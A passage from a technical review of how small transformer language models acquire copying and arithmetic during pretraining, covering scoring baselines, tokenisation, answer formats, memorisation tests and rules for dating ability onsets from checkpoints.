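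The best evidence on mixed training near this budget concerns comparisons rather than sums. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* also describes 163-million-parameter models trained on 1.1 billion tokens, of which up to 1% were synthetic sentences about which of two countries is larger. Models trained with no synthetic sentences, or with only 0.01%, never learned to compare countries and ended up favouring a country for its position in the question. With 0.1%, or about 1.1 million tokens, the correct comparison emerged at around update 2,500, and with 1% it emerged within the first 1,000 updates. The synthetic sentences matched the test questions word for word, so the same share might not be enough if their format differed.

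In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a mix of arithmetic and Shakespeare. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the models much more accurate, but adding more made no significant difference. Perhaps one example is enough to indicate that a sum comes next rather than verse.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 tiny transformers, with two or three layers each, trained only on arithmetic with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Many got more than 99.999% of problems right. If a text-only model fails at one-digit sums, its small size is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although a language model has to use most of its capacity for other things.

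As with positional analogies, a second training run with some sums mixed into the data is a useful check. If sums make up 1% of 300 million training tokens, the model sees 3 million tokens of them, or about 500,000 one-digit sums at six tokens each.

### What a model can score without adding

There are 100 one-digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and several strategies get some of them right without any addition.

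| Strategy | Sums right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always answer 9 | 10 |
| Repeat the last number | 10 |
| Repeat the larger number | 19 |
| If one number is 0, repeat the other; if not, answer 9 | 27 |
| Always begin with "1", when only the first digit counts | 47 |

The last row applies if the tokeniser splits 12 into "1" and "2" and the test checks only the first token. The answers to all 45 sums that total 10 or more begin with 1, as do the answers to 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. The test should therefore score the whole answer, including whether it stops in the right place. Leaving out sums that contain a zero removes the gain from copying and leaves 81 sums. Always answering 10, the best constant answer, gets nine of these right (11%).

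Solved examples in the prompt introduce another baseline, the score a model can get by copying an answer from them. If a tester draws ten examples at random from the 100 sums, the right answer will be among their answers in about half of all prompts. A model that copies the answer of the last example scores 6.7%. It is safer to choose examples that don't contain the right answer, either as a number to be added or as a result. Keeping the examples fixed while changing the question also helps reveal copying, because a model that copies from the examples will often give the same answer to different questions.

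Larger models can also appear to calculate when they are copying. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) had three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write out their working on school word problems before answering. The final answer matched the last number in the working 96 to 97% of the time overall, and 90.5 to 95.7% of the time when the answer was wrong.

A match alone proves little, since correct working normally ends with the correct answer. Liu therefore took problems the models had solved and replaced the right answer in the working with a wrong number, leaving the earlier steps correct.

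| Model | Right answer replaced with a wrong number | Working cut off before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6% right | 39.9% right |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4% right | 18.3% right |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0% right | 5.8% right |

When Liu added a wrong number after otherwise correct working, Qwen and Llama copied it 87 to 95% of the time, and Gemma 12 to 19%. All three models did better with no number to copy than with a wrong one, so copying had been hiding some of their ability to finish the calculation. Qwen copied the number 89% of the time after "the answer is" but 21% after "Note:".

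These experiments isolate the last step of answering, so the models may still have calculated something while writing the working. A bare sum has no working to copy from, but a very small model may still repeat one of the numbers in the prompt, especially since copying can appear early. The simplest check is to record what share of the model's wrong answers appear in the prompt.

### How number tokens change the task

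A model that uses one token per digit splits "157" into three tokens and needs vectors only for the ten digits, which appear constantly. If each number has its own token instead, the model needs a separate vector for every number but predicts a three-digit answer in one step. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

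When each number is a single token, addition is more like looking up an answer in a table. In *Convergent Evolution*, transformers learned nine-digit addition smoothly, but results varied on three-digit addition with one token per number. Accuracy on new sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens with one seed and the AdamW optimiser, but stayed at chance with another seed.

A model can still learn to generalise when each number is a single token. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 99.74% of new sums right after fine-tuning. The numbers being added went up to 260, so that no total exceeded 520, the largest number its tokeniser can represent as a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that even models with multi-digit tokens process numbers digit by digit internally, so the tokens don't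 fully determine how a model does arithmetic.

Tokens that group digits can also misalign the place values of two numbers. A tokeniser that takes groups of three from the left splits 1234 into "123" and "4", so the units digit 4 is its own token, while the units digit of 567 is inside a larger token. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding commas, as in "1,234", forced GPT-3.5 to group digits from the right, and its accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Printing the tokens of a few test items before running the test will reveal this problem, as well as a common mistake with spaces, since many tokenisers treat "7" and " 7" as different tokens.

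### The founding experiment

Lee and colleagues studied what makes a small transformer learn arithmetic from next-token prediction. Their main model had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and read one character at a time. They also trained models of up to 124 million parameters from scratch. The basic task was to add two numbers of up to three digits, and they tested the models only on pairs that were not in the training data.

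If both numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, only about one sum in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers. The researchers therefore built a set of 10,000 training sums that included all 100 one-digit sums and 900 two-digit sums, with about equal numbers of sums that needed zero, one, two and three carries. This balance improved accuracy on all types of sums.

The way they wrote the answer made a much larger difference.

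| Format | How 157 + 248 is written | Training sums needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 157+248=405 | not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reversed | $157+248=504$ | more than 4,000 |
| Short working | digit sums and carries, then 405 | 2,000 |
| Detailed working | every step written out, then 405 | 1,000 |

With the digits of each answer reversed, accuracy rose from near zero to almost perfect as the number of training sums increased from about 1,000 to 4,000. Each point on the curve is a separate model trained on a different number of sums, so the curve shows that a little more data can make a large difference to the finished model. The result is often cited as a sudden emergence of arithmetic, but it doesn't show that any one model learned to add suddenly during training.

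Only the reversed format also had a dollar sign at each end. Lee and colleagues had found that padding numbers to a fixed length improved both formats, and that the dollar sign could replace the padding. Some of the difference between the first two rows may therefore be due to the dollar signs. Small transformers can also learn the plain format. The nearly perfect models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* work from left to right, but they were trained on a practically unlimited supply of sums, with extra examples of the hardest carries.

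### Why reversing the digits helps

Reversing the answer lets the model write the units first, as people do on paper.

| Place | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 and 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Let a_i and b_i be the two digits in place i, counting from the right, and let k_i be the carry into that place. The digit to write, c_i, and the next carry are

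c_i = (a_i + b_i + k_i) mod 10,

k_{i+1} = 1 if a_i + b_i + k_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the model can recover it from what it has just written. A carry occurred exactly when a_i + b_i is greater than c_i. In the tens place, 5 + 4 = 9 is greater than the written 0, so the hundreds place needs an extra 1. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five others: two in the current place, two in the previous place, and the last digit written.

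When a model answers 248 + 157 in the usual order, it has to write the 4 in 405 first, and that digit can depend on every digit in the question. If 248 becomes 242, the answer becomes 399, so changing the units digit of one number changes the hundreds digit of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by altering digits that a trained model had supposedly already written. When they replaced the first two digits of the answer at random, the reversed-format model got the last digit right 81% of the time and was never off by more than 1, which is the size of error a wrong carry would cause. The plain-format model was right only 50% of the time and within 1 62% of the time. These results show that the reversed-format model relied mostly on the digits in the current place.

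The reversed format suits models trained on reversed sums. Ordinary text almost never writes 405 as 504, so a model trained only on such text should be tested in the plain format. Some tests, including one in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), reverse the two numbers being added as well as the answer, so their scores aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

Studies disagree about which digits models learn first. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers trained to add four numbers learned the highest digits first, whether or not the answer was reversed. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that loss fell more slowly on the higher digits, which it attributes to carries. The difference may come from how many numbers are added. The units digit of the answer depends on two digits when adding two numbers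 but on four when adding four, and it changes if any of them does. With four numbers, the leading digits alone still give a decent estimate of the answer's first digit. A test should record accuracy for each place separately, since whole-answer scores hide the order in which digits are learned.

### Addition as filling in a table

Lee and colleagues explained the sharp rise with training data by treating addition as a table in which row i and column j contain i + j. If N is the column of numbers from 1 to n, and **1** is a column of ones, the table is

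M = N**1**ᵀ + **1**Nᵀ.

This matrix has rank 2, so every row is a combination of the same two rows, and a few known entries determine many others. In an addition table, any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. For example, a model that has learned 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 + 7 = 12 can compute 3 + 4 as 10 + 9 − 12 = 7.

Each entry filled in this way can help to fill others. If too few entries are known, the process stops early, but slightly more can be enough to complete the whole table. For two-digit addition, a standard matrix-completion algorithm and the small transformer both began to succeed almost perfectly when given about 1,500 of the 10,000 entries.

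The match is striking, but it comes from a table of one size, and other results from the same study don't fit the completion explanation. A completion algorithm can't fill a row with no known entries. Lee and colleagues left out 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers, which empties half the rows and columns, but the reversed-format model still got 100% of sums with those numbers right. The sharp rise with reversed answers on three-digit sums also came at around 2,500 sums, too few to determine the 3,996 independent values in a general 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank 2.

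The model probably needed fewer examples because it worked with digits, which the table doesn't represent. For instance, it uses the same vector for the digit 5 in every number that contains a 5. When Lee and colleagues left all sums with a 5 in the units place out of the training data, the reversed-format model still got 66% of such sums right and 93% of sums overall, so it had partly applied what it had learned about 5 in other places. Matrix completion is still a plausible explanation for why a small increase in data can matter so much, but it doesn't describe how the transformer adds.

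### Memory, rules of thumb or carrying

A correct answer could come from a memorised fact, from several partial rules that together usually give the right number, or from a general carrying procedure. One-digit sums can't distinguish between these possibilities, because there are only 55 such sums if 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 count as one, and even a very small model could memorise them all.

A model can score well on longer sums with a rule that is only partly right. Suppose it adds the units and tens correctly but carries into the hundreds only when the two tens digits add up to 10 or more, ignoring any carry from the units. On random three-digit sums, it fails only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry, which happens in 10% × 45% = 4.5% of cases, so its accuracy is 95.5%. It would get 157 + 242 = 399 right but give 305 instead of 405 for 157 + 248. It would score zero on a test made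 up only of sums where the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds such rules in pretrained models. Many neurons each respond to a numerical pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and promote answers that fit it. No single neuron is reliable, but together they often favour the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, these neurons appeared gradually during training. Removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint examined, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

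Small models trained on sums can learn to carry. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of two-layer models mostly adds the digits in each place. In the second layer, attention determines which places need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it. The transformers in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* calculate a carry value for each pair of digits and then combine these values. In 157 + 248, the units certainly carry, and the tens, which add up to 9, carry if the units do. The model can therefore work out the hundreds digit before it writes any of the answer.

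*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because large pretrained models were never trained on data that forced them to carry systematically. This seems right, and it suggests that a text-only model of any size is more likely to use memory and partial rules than a carrying procedure.

The way the tester holds out sums determines which of these accounts a score can rule out.

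| Sums in the test | Memorised facts | Partial rules | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | right | mostly right | right |
| New pairs, scattered at random | wrong | mostly right | right |
| New pairs from a whole block of nearby numbers | wrong | often wrong | right |
| New pairs in which a carry passes through a 9 | wrong | often wrong | right |

A new pair should be new in both orders, since a model that has seen 248 + 157 has practically seen 157 + 248. Randomly chosen pairs are still an easy test, because the training set contains close neighbours such as 157 + 247 and 158 + 248. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) avoids this by leaving whole squares of the addition table, 10 to 40 numbers on a side, out of the training set. GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters did badly inside these squares, and more training data outside them helped little. This also limits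 what the excluded-number result of Lee and colleagues shows, because they chose those numbers at random and most still had neighbours in the training set.

The share of the table used for training matters too. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) lists all one million pairs of three-digit numbers and trains models on as few as 4,000 of them (0.4%). Only models with a special attention mask generalised well from so few. The reversed-format model also needed about 4,000 sums, but the transformers in this paper had to produce all the digits of the answer at once, so they couldn't use one digit to work out the next.

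For a text-trained model, the tester has to search the training text to find out which sums are new. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched 2.6 million training records for its test items. Of the 98 sums at each length, the records contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums. The paper also compared each sum with others that have the same result and the same carries, such as 157 + 248 and 158 + 247. If the model has seen only 157 + 248 and does clearly better on it, memory is the likely reason.

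Another control is to train the model on sums with random answers, which it can learn only by memorising them. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) did this with a 701,000-parameter model. If the same model learns real sums no faster than those with random answers, it is probably memorising both.

A model can memorise some answers and still have a general mechanism for addition. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), small models trained on four-digit addition with some wrong answers memorised those answers but added new numbers correctly. The general mechanism kept operating even on the sums whose wrong answers they had memorised. Failure on much longer numbers doesn't rule out carrying, because Lee and colleagues' models did badly on lengths absent from their training, even when they were nearly perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

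### Mixing operations

Learning to add can be easier for a small model if it also learns other operations. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on nested problems made up of maximum, minimum, median and sum. Sums wrapped round at 26, so 20 + 10 gave 4. The models wrote out intermediate steps. For each combination of operations, the researchers trained models of many sizes and estimated the size at which they began to get more than half of the final answers right.

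Maximum and minimum needed the smallest models. Adding the median to the training mixture roughly doubled the required size, and adding sums increased it by about another half. But training on sums alone needed the largest models, with at least twice as many parameters as models trained on mixtures that included sums. Of two models of the same size, the one trained on maximum, median and sum learned sums in about half as many updates as the one trained on sums alone.

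The models' number vectors suggest why. After mixed training, the vectors reflected numerical order and separated odd from even numbers, but after training on sums alone they showed no visible structure. To explain this, Both and colleagues propose that the sum-only models had memorised the addition table. They checked by shuffling the table's answers, which left memorisation as the obvious way to learn it. The shuffled table was slightly easier to learn than the real one.

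They also took a model that was too small to learn sums when trained on them alone, trained it on maximum and median, and then gradually switched to sums, which it began learning immediately. This is good evidence that the earlier operations helped. The claim about memorisation is less secure. Each test problem contained a group of three numbers that never occurred in training, but a model that had memorised all the pairs could still solve it one step at a time. A test with held-out pairs would be more informative.

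These results mean that if a very small language model fails to learn addition when trained only on sums, it isn't necessarily too small to learn it. Adding comparisons such as "which is larger, 7 or 4?" to the training data might be enough for the same model to succeed.

### Worked steps and language before sums

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, tracked how an 86-million-parameter model learned arithmetic from 90,000 worked examples in Indonesian. The examples covered all four operations on numbers of up to three digits, using a teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits. To add 157 and 248 this way, you write 3, then 39, then add 7 and 8 to get 15. The carried 1 changes 39 to 40, so the answer is 405.

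In the first of three training phases, the model mostly learned the wording, and accuracy stayed below 10%. Accuracy rose to about 60% in the second phase and was above 80% on new problems by the end of the third. Lumbantobing and Situngkir also blocked attention from one step of the working to another. Before accuracy rose, blocking a step that the next one needed already did more damage than blocking an irrelevant one. The model had learned which steps depended on which, but it still got simple parts such as 7 + 8 wrong, and final answers improved as these errors became rarer. Scoring only the final answers would have missed the first half of this process.

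Training on ordinary language first may also help. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models that had learned arithmetic without zero could then use it. The problems involved adding and subtracting two to four one-digit numbers, and zero appeared in training only as the last digit of answers such as 10. None of the models, which had 800,000 or 124 million parameters, could solve problems with zero afterwards, whether or not they had first trained on text.

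The 124-million-parameter model that had first trained on text got over 60% of new problems with zero right when 64 of its 10,000 training problems involved zero, and over 90% when 1,024 did. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples with zero than the same model without text training (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%).

Zeng and colleagues had removed arithmetic symbols and nearly all digits from the text, so the model can't have benefited from written sums. But they had converted many numbers to words, and phrases like "one hundred percent" or "fifty dollars" could still have taught it something about quantity. The language training was also much longer than a very small model's, at about 48 billion tokens (98,000 updates of 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens). Nobody seems to have tested whether the first few hundred million tokens would provide any of the same benefit.

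## Dating an onset and finding the order in which abilities appear

Finding out whether a model learned to copy before it learned to add requires dating both onsets. Each date depends on how often the model was tested and on the rule used to read the onset off the learning curve. Two people who apply different valid rules to the same results can disagree by 100 million tokens, a third of a small training run.

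### One curve, several dates

In this invented example, a researcher measures copying accuracy every 20 million tokens during a run of 300 million.

| Tokens (millions) | 20–60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 240 | 260–280 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 38% | 52% | 62% | 66% | 67% | 68% | 69% |

Common rules give very different onsets for this curve:

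| Rule | Onset |
|---|---|
| First correct top answer | 80 million |
| Bend in a three-piece line fit | 110 million |
| Steepest slope | 150 million |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 160 million |
| 50% accuracy | 180 million |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 200 million |
| 80% accuracy | never |

The date of a model's first correct answer depends heavily on the size of the test. If a model gets one prediction in a thousand right, a single block of 50 random tokens has about a 5% chance of including a correct prediction, while 20 blocks have about a 62% chance, so the larger test would give an earlier date for the same model. A correct answer may also be a lucky guess, because a model that picks at random from the tokens in the block is right 2% of the time.

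Aoyama and colleagues used the three-piece fit for their onset formula. They fitted three joined straight lines to each curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and took the first join as the onset. In the example, the first two lines meet at about 110 million tokens, where accuracy is only about 6%. The rule therefore dates the start of learning. That is useful for comparing runs, but it is a poor guide to when the model can do the task. A fitting program will also return a join for a curve that never rises, so someone has to check for a rise first. Aoyama and colleagues left out the models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer for this reason.

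The point of steepest slope marks the middle of the change. It is useful for comparing two measures that may be changing together, but an unusually low score followed by a normal one can create a false maximum in the slope.

A rule based on the model's own best score has a more serious problem, because the best score is unknown until training ends. If the run in the example had continued and reached 90%, the half-of-best date would have moved from 160 to 180 million tokens, even though the first 300 million were unchanged. The rule also assigns dates to models that never learn. If a model's accuracy peaks at 4%, the rule dates its onset to when it passed 2%, a score it could reach by guessing from the block. Chang and colleagues' rule for dating individual tokens had the same weakness.

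A fixed accuracy threshold avoids both problems and is the best main rule for most purposes, but noise tends to make the first crossing too early. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true accuracy is 40%, and the test has only 20 items. The model will pass by luck at about one checkpoint in four. Over five checkpoints, the chance of at least one false pass is about 75% if the errors are independent. Requiring three passes in a row reduces it to about 4%. A larger test is better still, and random-token blocks take almost no compute to generate.

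The threshold also has to allow for chance when the aim is to compare abilities. An accuracy of 50% is a real achievement in copying but pure guessing on a balanced ABA/ABB test. One solution is to rescale each score:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

An adjusted accuracy of one half then means a raw accuracy of 51% on a copying test where chance is 2%, 56% on one-digit sums without zeros, where always answering 10 scores 11%, and 75% on ABA/ABB, where chance is 50%.

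Even with this correction, the order of two abilities can depend on the threshold. Suppose one ability improves steadily from 0% at 40 million tokens to 100% at 240 million, and another improves steadily from 0% at 100 million to 100% at 140 million. The slower ability comes first at a threshold of 20% (80 million tokens against 108 million) but second at a threshold of 80% (200 million against 132 million). If the order changes between reasonable thresholds, it is reasonable to conclude that the two abilities developed over overlapping periods.

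### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

Measurements can only narrow a threshold date to an interval. In the example, accuracy passed 50% after 160 million tokens and no later than 180 million. Linear interpolation between the two scores gives 177 million, but this assumes that accuracy rose steadily between them.

If the researcher had saved checkpoints only at 100, 200 and 300 million tokens, the scores would have been 2%, 62% and 69%, and a rise spread over 100 million tokens would have looked like a jump. Thresholds of half the best accuracy, 80% of the best accuracy and a fixed 50% would all have put the onset at 200 million tokens. This agreement would not be evidence of an abrupt change, because it would result from the missing checkpoints.

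Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model. One holds the initial weights, ten follow at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are 1,000 updates apart. Each update uses about 2.1 million tokens.

| Pythia update | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million |
| 128 | 268 million |
| 256 | 537 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion |

After update 1,000, the gap between neighbouring public Pythia checkpoints covers seven times as many tokens as a whole 300-million-token training run. The earlier gaps are also wide. The onset formula predicts that Pythia begins copying at around update 410, but there are no public checkpoints between updates 256 and 512.

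This spacing limits what researchers can conclude. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares how much information about subject–verb agreement a model contains with how well the model uses it in its answers. In Pythia-6.9B, on sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, the measure of information had reached 0.95 by update 512, while the answers were still at chance. The answers had improved by update 1,000, the next checkpoint in the study. The information clearly came first, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long the delay was. The information may have arrived well before update 512, and the answers may have improved at any point between updates 512 and 1,000.

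Another example is the naming task, in which a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia-160M's accuracy at choosing between the two names starts near 50%, falls to its lowest measured value of 32% at update 2,000, and later rises almost to 100%. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, the true low point could be almost anywhere between updates 1,000 and 3,000. In a separately trained model of the same size, with checkpoints every 50 updates around the dip, they found the low point at update 2,850.

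The wide gaps between checkpoints also make it unclear how the recovery happened. At the official model's low point, the attention head that later does most to suppress "John" placed under 1% of its attention on the second "John", and at the next checkpoint it placed 85% there. The model processed 2.1 billion tokens between those checkpoints, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

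### A schedule for 300 million tokens

Researchers who train their own models can choose better checkpoint spacing. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, 20 of them before 100 million, which works well for early onsets. In a run of 300 million tokens, however, their schedule would leave checkpoints only at 100, 200 and 300 million after the first 20. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the onset formula predicts that copying accuracy will rise at about 151 million tokens, roughly midway between the checkpoints at 100 and 200 million.

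Even spacing is a better choice for a run this short:

| Part of the run | When to save | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | initial weights | 1 |
| First 4 million tokens | every million | 4 |
| 5 to 300 million tokens | every 5 million | 60 |

For a model with 50 million parameters stored at four bytes each, these 65 checkpoints take up about 13 gigabytes. The gap of 5 million tokens between checkpoints is about a tenth of the 48 million tokens before the predicted rise in attention, and an even smaller fraction of the tokens before the rise in accuracy. The formula can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, so saving checkpoints more often would do little to improve a comparison between runs.

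Closer spacing does matter for deciding whether a change was abrupt. To get it without using much storage, the researcher can run the copying test during training without saving the model each time, perhaps every million tokens, which is about every 61 updates at 16,384 tokens per update. If the curve shows a steep rise, the researcher can restart from the last checkpoint before it and save far more often, for example every half million tokens between 40 and 60 million. An exact restart also needs the optimiser's internal state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Saving the optimiser's state roughly triples the storage, to 39 gigabytes. If the repeated stretch doesn't reproduce the original scores at the next saved checkpoint, it is a slightly different run.

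### The order in larger models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026) provides the broadest evidence on order. Its implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or putting a verb in its -ing form, and 38 composite tasks, such as putting a verb in its -ing form and converting it to capitals. They dated each task by the first checkpoint at which a model's exact-match accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold.

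Copying came first, along with simple questions about which person a pronoun refers to. Changes of case followed, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge. Multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

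The paper describes nine models but reports 45 pairs, which requires ten models. The tenth is Pythia-2.8B, which is in the table of correlations but missing from the description. Leaving it out makes little difference, giving an average of 0.82. The paper also reports about 20 checkpoints per model over the first trillion tokens, which would put them about 50 billion tokens apart, but it states the spacing as roughly 20 billion.

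Agreement depends much more on the dating rule. A separate comparison covers the 36 pairs:

| Rule | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

For Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-13B, the correlation falls from 0.72 under the 50% rule to 0.09 under the half-of-best rule. The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still failing the task, whereas a fixed threshold marks when the model can do it. This explanation is reasonable given how the half-of-best rule behaves for a model that never learns.

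But tasks that a model never learned may also contribute to the high correlations. The researchers tied these tasks for last place in the order. Suppose two models fail the same 40 of 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders. Their expected rank correlation is still about 0.81 because of the shared failures. With 20 shared failures, it is about 0.52. A threshold set relative to the model's best score on each task removes most of these ties, since even a very low best score gives the task a date. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the same tasks are easy or hard for different models, but weaker evidence that models learn the easier tasks in the same order. Recomputing the correlation using only tasks that both models learned would test the order separately.

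In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it preceded one of its parts, and in three it preceded both. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version asks for the first letter of a sentence, while the composite versions ask for the first letter of a single word. The simple version may therefore have been harder, and any measured order of abilities depends partly on the test formats.

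For very small models, the reported order is only suggestive. The study left out models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and it sampled checkpoints every 20 billion tokens, so a 300-million-token run would end long before the second sample. The tests are also small, with 20 items for copying and ten each for string analogies and basic arithmetic, so one answer changes an analogy or arithmetic score by ten percentage points. It is still believable that copying appears early, because studies with much closer checkpoints also find this. The study gives much less reason to expect analogies and addition to appear in a particular order.

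### Training on logic before language

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tested smaller models, with 254 million parameters, on some of these tasks. They trained one model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained three others first on about 2.6 billion tokens of symbolic data: formal logical derivations, nested brackets and similar formal languages, or operations such as sorting lists. Before training these three on English, they kept the transformer layers but replaced the token vectors and the output layer, so anything useful that carried over had to be in the transformer layers.

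The model that began with logic reached an average of 80% on 17 tasks, including copying, with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model trained only on English. At the end of training, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the English-only model, 80.3% for the model that began with formal languages and 76.8% for the one that began with list operations. Prior training can clearly change when abilities appear, although each result comes from one run. The logic sequences were up to 2,048 tokens long, while the formal-language and list sequences were limited to 128, so practice with long contexts may explain part of the advantage.

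The order in which abilities appeared changed less than their onset dates. The rank correlation between the English-only and logic-first models was 0.80, close to the average in the larger study, but it covers only 14 tasks and has an approximate 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.93. The correlation between the formal-language-first and logic-first models was 0.56. These results fit a broadly stable order but can't rule out substantial changes.

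These runs are a better match in model size, but their checkpoints are too far apart to show how copying begins. Four GPUs each processed 96 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, and Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 updates, so the first one comes after about 1.6 billion tokens. For these settings, the onset formula predicts that attention starts to rise at about 460 million tokens and accuracy at about 630 million. The early part of the copying curve would be over before the first checkpoint. The symbolic stage alone is almost nine times as long as a whole run of 300 million tokens. If a small-budget run includes such a stage, its onset date should count the symbolic tokens. Otherwise, a model could appear to learn copying early only because part of its training was left out.

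### Abilities that appear and vanish

Some abilities don't last, but dating an onset by the first time a model passes a test assumes that they do. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on simple stories. On most tests of word associations, the model appeared to learn the associations permanently. On three of eight tests of sentence structure, accuracy peaked between updates 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five seeds.

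| Structural test | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

The first of these is clearly a collapse, while the other two are partial losses. Every seed showed the same pattern, so one unlucky run can't explain it, but the results cover only one model size and one kind of text.

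*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, tracked more closely how a model lost a single rule, in a run almost exactly the size of those discussed here. They trained 11.5-million-parameter models for 4,400 updates of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 288 million tokens, and tested whether a model continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". In one model trained on web text, accuracy reached 94% by update 925 (61 million tokens) but had fallen close to zero by update 3,500 (229 million). The model still got "Tom cried because" right every time, and the loss curve showed no sign of the change.

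The model could still produce a pronoun in that place, but its general preference for "he", the more common pronoun in the text, had grown strong enough to override the name. In both runs where the researchers could measure this reliably, the average preference switched from "she" to "he" within 100 updates of the fall in accuracy.

The training text largely determined whether the rule lasted. It survived in all nine runs on *TinyStories*, where "she" often follows a girl's name, and in none of the web runs. When the researchers changed every "she" that followed a girl's name in the stories to "he", the rule disappeared in all three seeds. Adding examples of the rule to the web text did not bring it back, even at three times their density in the stories, so the number of supporting examples can't be the whole explanation.

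Small models seem most likely to lose an ability after gaining it. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the pronoun rule appeared early at every size, but later declined in models with fewer than 410 million parameters. The decline was deepest in the 70-million-parameter model.

None of these tests involves copying random tokens, an ability that models may be less likely to lose. In 2023, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reported that models trained on synthetic data learned to use examples in the context and later stopped, while their training loss kept falling. The data allowed them to answer correctly from memory instead. Memory can't replace copying when the tokens are random, and Niu and colleagues found that the larger Pythia models still copied almost perfectly at the end of training. But Pythia-70M scored only 5% on the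 same test, although Aoyama and colleagues could date when an induction head formed in it. Its final score doesn't show whether it never learned to copy ten tokens or learned and then lost the ability.

Several methods fail when an ability can disappear. Testing only the final model would suggest that it never learned the pronoun rule. A binary search over the whole of training would give the same result, because the model fails at both ends. The three-piece fit assumes a plateau after the rise, so a later fall can shift the fitted bend away from the true one. Widely spaced checkpoints can miss the ability entirely. The pronoun rule lasted for only about 120 million tokens, from update 925 to the start of the collapse at about update 2,800, which is a small fraction of the gap between Pythia's later checkpoints.

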